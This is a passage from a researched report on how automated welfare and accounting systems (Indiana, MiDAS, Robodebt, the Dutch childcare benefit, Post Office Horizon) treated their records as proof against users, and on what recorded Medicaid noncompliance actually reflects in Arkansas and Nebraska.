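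A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the recession was pushing food stamp enrolment up across the state. If enrolment rises by 10% in counties without the system and stays flat in counties with it, the system has probably held enrolment down by about 9%, even though nobody's numbers fell. The basic form of their model is:

log(enrolment in county *c* in month *t*) = *a*<sub>c</sub> + *b*<sub>t</sub> + *δD*<sub>ct</sub> + *βX*<sub>ct</sub> + error

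Here *a*<sub>c</sub> captures lasting differences between counties, and *b*<sub>t</sub> captures anything that affected every county in the same month. *X*<sub>ct</sub> stands for the make-up of the county's population. *D*<sub>ct</sub> is 1 once the county has the new system and 0 before, so *δ* measures the system's effect. The one-year results use a separate estimate of the effect for each quarter.

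The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without IBM's system. That can't be tested directly, but food stamp enrolment had moved almost in parallel in both for 18 years. The table shows how far enrolment fell relative to the other counties, and the average change in the share of recipients leaving each month over the first three years.

| Programme | Enrolment after one year | Usual time between renewals | Monthly exit rate |
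|---|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash aid) | 24% lower | 6 months | up 1.05 percentage points |
| SNAP (food stamps) | 15% lower | 6 to 12 months | up 0.74 percentage points |
| Medicaid | 4% lower | 12 months | up 0.04 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero |

The losses were largest in TANF, which people had to renew most often. TANF recipients also tend to be poorer, which might have explained the difference, so Wu and Meyer looked separately at people who were receiving all three benefits before the rollout. They were still much more likely to lose TANF than Medicaid, which points to the renewal process. At each renewal, the system could lose a document or the recipient could miss a deadline.

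Among first-time applicants, the system mostly kept out less needy people, perhaps because they could more easily decide that the benefit was not worth the trouble. New food stamp recipients in the affected counties therefore had incomes 8.9% lower than expected. Among existing recipients, the system pushed out needier people. Those who left food stamps had incomes 7.9% lower than expected and a disability rate 5.1% higher. If Wu and Meyer had looked only at the average recipient, the system would have appeared to direct benefits towards the people who needed them most.

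Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the affected counties six years after the rollout began, long after IBM had left. But the Medicaid results are the least certain. Even the short-term fall was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that allowed for neighbouring counties being affected together. The falls in TANF and food stamps were more robust to that test.

The study is strong evidence that the new system caused people to lose benefits or never receive them, but it measures enrolment, not whether the recorded reasons were true. The missing recipients include people whose documents disappeared, who gave up, or who ignored a letter, and perhaps some who had never qualified. Federal figures cited by the Los Angeles Times come somewhat closer to measuring mistakes. The rate at which Indiana wrongly denied or closed food stamp cases more than doubled to just over 13% in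 the 2008 fiscal year, but that rate includes errors that had nothing to do with lost documents.

The number of false codes could be higher or lower than the fall in enrolment. Enrolment drops when someone hangs up after half an hour on hold and never applies, even though no code is issued. And if a recipient's payslip was lost in Marion but she won her food stamps back two months later, she has a false code on her file but is counted as enrolled again by the end of the year.

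## What happens when the computer's record is taken as proof against the user?

An Indiana applicant whose fax disappeared lost her benefit. Public bodies in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Britain went further. They used their own records to conclude that people owed money, had cheated or had stolen, and left those people to show otherwise. Audits, inquiries and courts have since examined all four cases.

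### Michigan: silence as a sign of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Until August 2015, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without a staff member looking at the case.

A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' allegations as true because the case had not reached trial. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with other records, such as employers' wage reports. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information, but did not explain the discrepancy. If she did not answer within ten days, or if the program classed her answers as signs of dishonesty, MiDAS recorded fraud.

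The agency often sent the questionnaire only to the claimant's online benefits account. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided cases going back as far as 2007, so some of those accounts belonged to people who had stopped claiming years before and had no reason to log in. When nobody answered, the program recorded that the person had meant to deceive, even though the lack of an answer was all it could establish.

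The discrepancy was often false too. Employers reported wages quarterly, while claimants reported them weekly. Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and truthfully reports no wages for the other seven. Averaged over all 13 weeks, his pay is $600 a week, so he appears to have hidden $600 in every week he claimed. This kind of averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in one batch of reviewed cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

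People found guilty of fraud had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount. A $3,000 overpayment could become a $15,000 debt, which the state could collect from wages and tax refunds.

The best-known figure about MiDAS is its 93 per cent error rate. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind it. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud. The computer alone had decided the re-examined cases, so the rate does not apply to all 53,633.

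Michigan later finished a larger review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). An investigator had been involved in 22,589 of the cases, and the state reversed 44 per cent of those. That leaves roughly 34,000 reversals among the other 40,195 cases, or about 85 per cent. Investigators seem to have helped, though they may also have received different kinds of cases. Even so, a fraud finding that is reversed 44 per cent of the time is a poor basis for seizing someone's wages.

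A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had reported everything correctly. The state said that in most reversals people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier figure of 72 per cent for averaging, though both could be right if averaging often exaggerated a smaller, real overpayment. Either way, the 93 and 85 per cent figures are error rates for the accusation of fraud, and the share of people who owed nothing must be lower.

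Claimants' lawyers, the state auditor and a congressman, Sander Levin, who pressed for a review, brought the errors to light. According to Michigan Public (2016), the governor's office first replied that state law did not allow it to reopen cases more than a year old. Levin said the US Department of Labor had told his office that the state could reopen older cases if it had not followed federal rules in handling them. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the auditor also found that the agency had given people accused in 2014 inadequate notice, which kept them from appealing in time.

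Notice became the central issue in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late, counting from the date of its fraud letters. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the filing period began when the state took someone's money, which was when many people first learned of the accusation. In 2022 the same court held that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The case settled for $20 million. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that they had waited nearly nine years. In *Cahoo*, the federal appeals court had allowed due process claims against agency officials to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

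### Australia: a year's income divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the earnings that people on working-age benefits reported every fortnight with the tax office's figure for the whole year. Where a recipient did not supply other evidence, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above A$100 a fortnight. Anna earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Ben has no income in the first half of the year. In the second half he earns A$2,000 a fortnight but claims the benefit and falsely reports no earnings.

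The tax office has A$26,000 on record for each of them. Divided by 26, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. Over 13 fortnights the calculated debt is A$5,850.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income on the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Benefit received | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Actual earnings per fortnight while claiming | A$0 | A$2,000 |
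| Debt by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$7,150 |

Averaging is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount all year. It gives Anna a false debt and misses A$1,300 that Ben owes. The annual figure was accurate in both cases, and a mismatch with reported earnings was a fair reason to ask questions. But the figure could not establish whether either of them owed money, because it did not show when they had worked.

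Before Robodebt, officials who noticed a mismatch usually looked into it and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. The scheme moved that work to recipients, who received letters asking them to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for a job they had left five years earlier. If they had moved and never saw the letter, or if their employer had gone out of business and they had thrown away their payslips, the system averaged their income. It often added a 10 per cent recovery fee to the debt. Some people first heard of the debt from a collection agency.

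Deanna Amato challenged a debt of about A$2,750, for which the government had already taken her tax refund. After she sued, officials obtained her actual pay records and calculated that she had been overpaid by A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had had no material that could show she owed the debt. It had settled an earlier challenge from Madeleine Masterton by reducing her debt to zero, which left the court with no dispute to decide.

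The concession ended the scheme. When the Federal Court approved a first class-action settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the social services department had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, and that the proposal put to cabinet left out this advice. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected that finding.

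That evidence reopened the class action. The first settlement, which paid out about A$112 million, predated what the Commission uncovered, as SBS notes. The claimants appealed, now alleging misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The government agreed to a new settlement of A$548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Of this, A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The court approved it on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), whose headnote calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment is about A$3,800.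 The settlement does not establish misfeasance, and people who did not register will receive nothing.

### The Netherlands: one missing payment, a whole year's benefit

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must add some of their own money to pay the childcare provider. The tax authority checks the costs afterwards. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not account for the full cost lost the benefit for the whole year.

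Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents should pay €2,000 but can show payments of only €1,800. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they must repay the full €10,000. If the authority reduced the benefit in proportion to the unproven cost, they would owe €167. A record showing that the parents had paid €200 too little would be accurate. The fault lies in the rule, which turned that shortfall into a debt that few families on modest incomes could repay.

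Many parents then received a second label, "intent or gross negligence". Parents with this label could not ask for repayments based on what they could afford, as people with ordinary debts could, and they were shut out of arrangements for settling problem debts. The government later accepted that officials had often applied the label without good grounds, and it compensated parents. An unsigned contract or an unpaid contribution does not show intent, because either may come from confusion or lack of money.

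The authority was harshest with families who used childcare agencies it suspected of fraud. The National Ombudsman examined a group of 232 such families in a 2017 report whose title translates as *No power play but fair play*. The authority had stopped their benefits before establishing that any particular family had done anything wrong. It had then asked for more evidence without making clear what was missing, and had taken far too long to deal with objections. These parents faced much the same difficulty as an Indiana applicant whose letter did not name the document. In 2019, an official committee led by Piet Hein Donner concluded that the authority had treated the group with institutional bias.

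Software helped choose whom to check. From 2013 the authority used a model, trained on earlier cases, that gave applications a risk score. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reports that having a non-Dutch nationality raised the score, and that officials who received high-scoring files got no explanation of the result. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model could send a family's file to an official, but the debt came from the all-or-nothing rule, which people had chosen and courts had approved.

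The rule lasted so long because of the courts. Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the tax authority's reading of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed proportionate reductions all along. Two years later the court acknowledged in a review of its own decisions that it had held to the strict reading for too long. By then the lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of parliament, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had forced the matter into public view. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, held ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts responsible. The government resigned the following month. Parents recognised as victims have since received at least €30,000 each.

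### Britain: the shortfall on the screen

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, counted their cash and stock at the end of each accounting period and compared the total with Horizon's. If Horizon's figure was higher, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

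A shortfall can mean that someone stole money, gave a customer too much change, or keyed in the wrong amount, or that Horizon's figure was wrong. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller outlet. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a £24,000 discrepancy in the accounts. Anyone who read only the transaction list would have seen four entries by the user.

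Mr Justice Fraser considered this bug, among others, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), a civil case brought by about 550 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. He found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was better but still had a significant number of faults. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon could not be at fault with "maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert or change branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

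Subpostmasters found it very hard to prove any of this themselves. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 a judge held that, because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's error records. He lost, and the costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

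Subpostmasters found it hard to avoid signing their accounts, since a branch could not move into the next accounting period until they had declared the figures. Some entered cash they did not have in order to keep trading. The Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, could then charge them with false accounting, even though the shortfall they had covered up may never have existed.

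In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about the faults. It also held that the Post Office had in effect sought to "reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. Ministers accepted that this would also clear some guilty people, because reviewing every case separately would have taken too long.

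The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites more than 900 convictions of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Nobody in the Post Office seems to have taken the increase as a reason to doubt Horizon, the new computer system. The increase could also have meant that Horizon was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed, and only an investigation of the system could have shown which explanation was right.

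The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, on the harm to victims and on compensation, in July 2025. Its *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who had to repay small sums and others who went to prison. The inquiry put the number of wrongful convictions at about 1,000 and found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The inquiry also concluded that senior people at the Post Office should have known Horizon was faulty while they maintained it was accurate. The rest of the report could not appear before September 2026, as Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* explains, and the police were waiting for it before recommending charges to the Crown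 Prosecution Service. By the end of November 2026 the police were concentrating on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act had instead required whoever relied on a computer record to show that the machine had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section as burdensome and of little benefit. The presumption replaced it in 2000, soon after Horizon reached Post Office branches.

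A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she is unlikely to get the evidence she needs without access to the system. The other side usually controls that access, and she has to know that an error log exists before she can ask for it. The presumption suits a familiar device such as a clock, which tends to fail in ways people notice. A large accounting system can process nearly every transaction correctly and still make an error in one branch's accounts on a single afternoon.

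Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords held in *R v Shephard* that a witness familiar with a computer's ordinary operation could satisfy the section without being an expert. A Post Office manager who believed Horizon was reliable might have met that test. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, and the Court of Appeal quashed convictions largely because the Post Office had withheld what it knew about Horizon's faults. Changing the burden of proof helps most when it comes with a duty to disclose known faults.

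Reform has moved slowly. The government asked for evidence between January and April 2025, and in February 2026 a group of peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would restore something like section 69. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but objected that the amendment was too broad. Text messages, medical records and vehicle-licensing printouts are all computer evidence, she said, and having to prove every time that the computer worked could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw convictions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's output as a different matter.

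The peers came back in March with a version that largely met this point. It would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, they withdrew it on the understanding that the government would act through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, said that France, Germany and India all set stricter requirements for computer evidence and that their courts still function. He also complained that the government's approach leaves the presumption in place.

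On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft amendments to those rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The draft concerned how prosecutors comply with existing legislation on hearsay and on evidence from the same computer system. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not include the draft and left the part on hearsay unchanged. Even if the draft is adopted, courts will still start from the presumption that the computer was right.

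The question still matters to people convicted on older evidence. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks and also had faults. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture cases and that the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. By November, a third case had been referred to the court.

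### What the cases share, and where they differ

In each case, the organisation had a record that justified questioning the user, but it treated that record as proof. The information that could have settled the question was elsewhere.

| Case | What the record established | What the organisation concluded | What could have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Wages for a quarter, and no reply | The claimant committed fraud | Weekly pay records, and a conversation |
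| Robodebt | Income for a year | The recipient owed money for particular fortnights | Payslips, or the employer's payroll |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Part of the cost unpaid or unproven | The parents had no right to any of the benefit | A proportionate calculation from the parents' payments |
| Horizon | Cash below the computer's figure | The subpostmaster lost or took the money | Fujitsu's error logs and full transaction data |

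Users' chances of clearing themselves depended heavily on who held the missing evidence. An Australian who had kept an old payslip could defeat a Robodebt claim in an afternoon, and some did. A subpostmaster could search the branch for a week and find nothing, because the evidence was on Fujitsu's servers. Requiring users to disprove the record is harsh even when they hold the evidence, and it leaves them almost no chance when they don't. All four organisations already had the evidence or could have obtained it more easily than the people they accused.

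The software went wrong in different ways. Horizon had bugs that its designers would have agreed were mistakes, such as recording one transfer four times. Robodebt divided by 26 correctly every time, and MiDAS also seems largely to have followed the rules it was given. Testing those two programs against their specifications would have found little, because the specifications themselves were wrong. In the Dutch case, the decisive rule could be applied without a computer.

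None of the four cases needed advanced AI. The only model trained on data was the Dutch risk score, which selected families for checking but did not calculate what they owed. Better models might avoid some of these errors. For instance, a system that could read payslips would make it less necessary to average income. But a more accurate matching program would not have helped a Michigan claimant if the agency still counted an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

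The errors also differ from the ones in Indiana. An auditor can often find a false debt by repeating the calculation with better data, as officials did for Amato. A false noncompliance code misstates what someone did and may sit beside figures that are all correct, so the auditor has to look for the lost document or the failed call. MiDAS came closest to combining the two errors, since it took a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. But its 85 per cent error rate cannot be used as the share of noncompliance codes that are false. The state reversed fraud findings when it could not show intent, including for people who really had ignored the questionnaire and for whom a code that said only "did not reply" would have been accurate.

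## How much recorded noncompliance is the user's own doing?

Some of the people MiDAS accused had ignored its questionnaire. People leave official letters unopened, put forms off past the deadline, or decide that a benefit isn't worth the trouble. A noncompliance code is accurate for all of them. If most people with such codes fit this description, misplaced blame is a smaller problem than the scandals in Michigan and Australia suggest.

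Some people also have a good reason not to answer. A woman who finds a job with health insurance in March gains little by returning a Medicaid form in June. In early 2024 KFF surveyed people about the "unwinding", when states resumed checking everyone's eligibility for Medicaid after a pause during the pandemic. Among adults who had lost Medicaid for any reason, 28% had other insurance by the time of the survey, 23% were uninsured, and 47% were back on Medicaid, so a large share had probably qualified all along. These figures don't show who caused the loss of coverage.

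### Hurdles as a way of choosing who gets help

Some economists argue that paperwork can be useful because it deters people. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser note that an agency often can't tell who needs help most. If a tedious procedure is a greater burden for better-off applicants than for poor ones, the better-off will choose to stay away, and the agency can spend more on the rest.

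Suppose a programme divides $12,000 equally among everyone who claims, and 100 poor people and 100 better-off people qualify. With no hurdle, everyone claims and gets $60. The agency then adds a form that takes three hours to fill in. That time is worth $30 to a poor applicant, who values it at $10 an hour, and $135 to a better-off applicant, who values it at $45 an hour. If only the poor apply, each gets $120, which is too little to make the form worthwhile for a better-off person. After subtracting the value of her time, each poor applicant gains $90, which is $30 more than she got without the form, even though the three hours produce nothing of value.

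The argument fails if the hurdle is a greater burden on the poor. An applicant with no computer might need 13 hours of bus rides and library visits. At $10 an hour, that time is worth $130, and she would drop out too. The argument also fails if applicants don't know roughly what the benefit is worth to them.

A hurdle can only sort people if they control whether they clear it. An agency that loses 4% of its forms at random turns away people who have already spent the three hours, regardless of how much they need the money. So even where Nichols and Zeckhauser are right about requiring the form, their argument does not justify losing completed ones.

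Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo tested the idea in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), a randomised experiment with about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over. All were on Medicaid and probably eligible for food stamps but not receiving them. Over nine months, 6% of those who got no letter enrolled. A letter telling people that they probably qualified raised this to 11%, and a letter that also offered help applying raised it to 18%. The people who enrolled because of the letters had higher incomes and were less ill than those who enrolled without them, as the hurdles argument predicts, though everyone in the experiment was poor enough for Medicaid. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also point out that if people underestimate what they would receive, helping them apply can still do more good than harm.

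The experiment also supports the simpler claim that people often don't respond. More than four in five did not enrol even when someone offered to help with the paperwork. Some may not have qualified, but a lost document is unlikely to explain why most of them didn't enrol.

Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found the opposite pattern of need in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019). They studied areas where the Social Security Administration had closed a local office that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications fell by about 10% and the number of new recipients by about 16%. If 100 people had applied before a closure and 50 had succeeded, there would be 10 fewer applicants afterwards and 8 fewer successes, so the people who stayed away were apparently more likely than average to qualify. Others may have applied without the office's help and been rejected because their applications were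 weak. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to deter people more than the longer journey did.

Wu and Meyer found both patterns in Indiana, where the new system mostly kept out less needy first-time applicants but pushed out needier people who were already enrolled. Deshpande and Li's results concern first applications, though, so the timing of the hurdle can't explain everything, and it probably also matters who faces it. A form that only annoys a healthy pensioner may be impossible for someone with a severe mental illness.

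An agency's own choices can also change how many people fail. San Francisco assigned food stamp renewal interviews to dates more or less at random. *Program Recertification Costs* (Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville, 2021) found that households with interviews at the end of the month were about a fifth less likely to renew than those with interviews at the start, because they had less time to reschedule a missed interview. The two groups presumably contained the same proportion of careless people, so the interview date caused the difference. Even so, a household that ran out of time would appear in the records as having missed its interview.

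### Arkansas, 2018

In Arkansas, researchers could compare what people were doing with what the state had recorded. From June 2018 the state required Medicaid recipients in their thirties and forties to work, volunteer or study for 80 hours a month, unless they were exempt. Those the state could not clear from its own data had to report their hours every month on a website that closed from 9 pm to 7 am. The state did not accept reports by phone until December. Anyone who missed three months in a calendar year lost coverage until the next year. About a quarter of those subject to the rule, 18,164 people, had lost coverage by the end of 2018. A federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

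*Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas* (Benjamin Sommers, Anna Goldman, Robert Blendon and colleagues, 2019) reports a phone survey of nearly 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states. More than 95% of the Arkansans targeted by the work requirement already met it or should have been exempt, and a third had not heard of it. In the targeted age group, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5% between 2016 and 2018, and employment did not rise significantly.

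A rough calculation shows how far these findings are from the state's records. If about 73,000 people were subject to the rule and 5% failed to meet it, about 3,700 people broke the rule. Even if all of them lost coverage, about 14,500 of the 18,164 losses, or 80%, would have fallen on people who had met the rule or were exempt. The survey relied on people's own accounts, and its sample of low-income adults does not match the state's list exactly. But the true failure rate would have to be above 12% for people who broke the rule to account for even half the losses.

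Nearly everyone the state recorded as failing had reported nothing, however, so the entry "did not report" was usually true, and the 80% is not the share of people falsely blamed. The entry became false when officials or the public read it as "did not work". It is harder to say whether people were at fault for not reporting if they had not heard of the rule, or if they worked all day and found the website closed at night.

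Supporters of the policy reasonably replied that people who had lost coverage could sign up again in January 2019, and only about one in ten soon did. Federal officials suggested that most of the others had found jobs or other insurance. Some surely had, but the survey showed no general rise in employment, and people who hadn't understood why they lost coverage may not have known they could return. In a 2020 follow-up study, Sommers and colleagues found that more than half of those who had lost Medicaid in the previous year had put off care because of its cost.

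### Forms that states should not have needed

The fault in states' automatic renewals in 2023 was different, because many of the people it affected really hadn't returned the form. It sent whole households a form that some members didn't need. Suppose two parents and a child live on 180% of the poverty line. In most states the parents would no longer qualify for Medicaid, but the child would. The parents, knowing they earned too much, might sensibly have thrown the form away, and the child would then have lost coverage.

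CMS wrote to all states on 30 August 2023 to say that they had to test each person separately. Three weeks later it announced the nearly 500,000 reinstatements. Nevada and Pennsylvania each expected to restore more than 100,000. CMS also told the affected states to stop ending people's coverage in this way until they had fixed the problem.

By then, states had ended coverage for roughly 5 million people for procedural reasons, according to KFF's running count. This one fault may therefore have accounted for about a tenth of those losses, not counting any caused by lost documents or unanswered phones. To find the fault, someone had to ask why the state had sent parents the form, because many parents asked only whether they had returned it would truthfully have said no.

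### Nebraska, 2026

Nebraska began applying the new federal work requirement to Medicaid applicants on 1 May 2026, eight months before the law required it to. It started checking existing members whose renewals were due on or after 31 July. About 70,000 people are subject to the rule.

Nebraska first checks the data it already has, which leaves fewer documents to lose. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, told Tradeoffs that the state can clear about 74% of people without asking them for anything. Anyone who earns at least $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, meets the work requirement. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), 2,449 members renewed by meeting the requirement rather than through an exemption, and 97% of them qualified based on income.

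Everyone else has to answer a notice within 30 days. The table combines percentages from Georgetown's analysis with counts through August from *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements* by Nebraska Appleseed, an advocacy group that opposes the policy. The last row is approximate because it assumes that the percentages apply to those counts.

| | New applicants | Existing members |
|---|---|---|
| Denied or dropped under the work requirement | 557 | 533 |
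| Share recorded as procedural, such as not providing information | 84% | 92% |
| Approximate number | 468 | 490 |

Procedural reasons account for roughly 960 of the 1,090 denials and losses. That count may be far too low, because the state put another 4,434 applicants under "any other reason". Many of them may have earned too much for Medicaid, but Georgetown Center for Children and Families could not tell whether the category also includes people who had trouble with the paperwork. If all 4,434 had trouble with it, there would be more than 5,000 procedural denials and losses.

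The state's spokesman, Jeff Powell, told Pradhan that the rollout "has been very successful", since 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or were excluded from it, and 93% of existing members kept their coverage. But the 93% includes everyone the state cleared automatically. If those people were 74% of the members up for renewal and all of them kept their coverage, then the 7% who lost it came from the other 26%, so about 27% of the people who had to do something lost coverage. The 74% varies from month to month and may not fit this group exactly, but the calculation gives a better idea than the 93% of how people fared with the form.

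Some of the 27% probably ignored the letter or knew that they no longer qualified. Nebraska had sent more than 75,000 letters, 38,000 text messages and 10,000 emails. It accepts replies online, by phone, by post or in person, whereas Arkansas at first accepted them only online. Nebraska also lets people use a form to declare certain activities and exemptions, such as volunteering or a medical condition.

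Evidence also points to problems on the state's side. When a Tradeoffs producer tested the Medicaid help line, she called several times before reaching anyone, waited about 30 minutes, and was cut off once. The governor had said the state would not add staff for the new rules, and in July he froze hiring across the government, according to Pradhan.

State employees have also given people wrong information. Nebraska Appleseed reports that one told a legally blind mother she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14. She was not in the group covered by the work requirement, but no notice or web page showed which group she was in. Two employees guessed wrongly before a third could check. While she believed she would lose coverage, she considered having a medically necessary port removed. The state never wrongly coded her as noncompliant, but a person who gets the same wrong answer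 from the help line might not bother to return a form.

Eli McCreary, of Omaha, says he lost coverage. He was 64 and had recently been diagnosed with kidney cancer when a hospital told him that he was no longer insured. A call centre representative then told him, "you haven't fulfilled your work requirement". He also has diabetes and a lung disease that makes it hard to breathe, and a drug treatment programme had discharged him in March. The state exempts people with serious or complex medical conditions, so he very probably should not have had to work. His cancer care was delayed by more than two months. Neither Pradhan nor Nebraska Appleseed establishes whether the state had asked him for information or whether he had answered, so we can't fairly judge what went wrong.

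Nebraska has acknowledged that it may have wrongly ended coverage for some people who were exempt from its work requirement. The state exempts people who lived in any of 14 counties during periods of high unemployment or after wildfires and storms. On its *Work Requirements* page, Nebraska DHHS promises to reprocess the case of anyone from those counties who lost coverage for not meeting the requirement, without the person having to do anything. This is a sensible remedy, because people who don't know they were exempt are unlikely to complain. The page gives no number of such cases.

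Nebraska's losses may not predict those in other states. Nebraska runs its own eligibility computer system and has relatively few people to check, whereas many states have older systems and larger populations. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) adds that Nebraska's willingness to accept people's own declarations should reduce early losses. In a survey it cites, 29 of 43 affected states also planned to accept declarations, but CMS wanted states to verify them.

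On 13 November the federal government gave states the option to wait until July 2027, instead of January, to start dropping people who don't meet the requirement. States have until 11 December to decide, Galewitz reports. States that started early could already choose a "hold harmless" period, during which nobody would lose coverage over the requirement, according to CBPP, a policy research organisation. Nebraska nonetheless began ending people's coverage in August. A state that waits could use the extra time to find out why people don't answer, before they lose coverage for it.

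### Three groups under one code

The phrase "failing to provide requested information" can cover three groups of people:

- **Did not respond.** The request arrived, the person had a workable way to answer, and she didn't. She may have forgotten, lost interest, or found other insurance.
- **Could not respond.** The letter went to an old address, she was in hospital, the website was closed, or nobody answered the phone.
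- **Responded but was not recorded.** She sent what the agency wanted, and it never reached her file.

Whether the agency needed to ask at all is a separate question. Whichever of the three groups a family in the 2023 case belonged to, its children should have kept their coverage. The line between "did not" and "could not" is also partly a matter of judgement. For example, an Arkansan who had never heard of the rule could have used the website in the daytime but had no reason to.

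An agency's next step should depend on why the noncompliance was recorded. Reminders may help people who forgot, but they don't help someone who can't get through on the phone, and they mislead someone who has already replied.

Most of the available evidence cannot separate the groups:

| Source | What it can separate |
|---|---|
| Nebraska's published reason codes | None of the groups, since all three can appear as not providing information |
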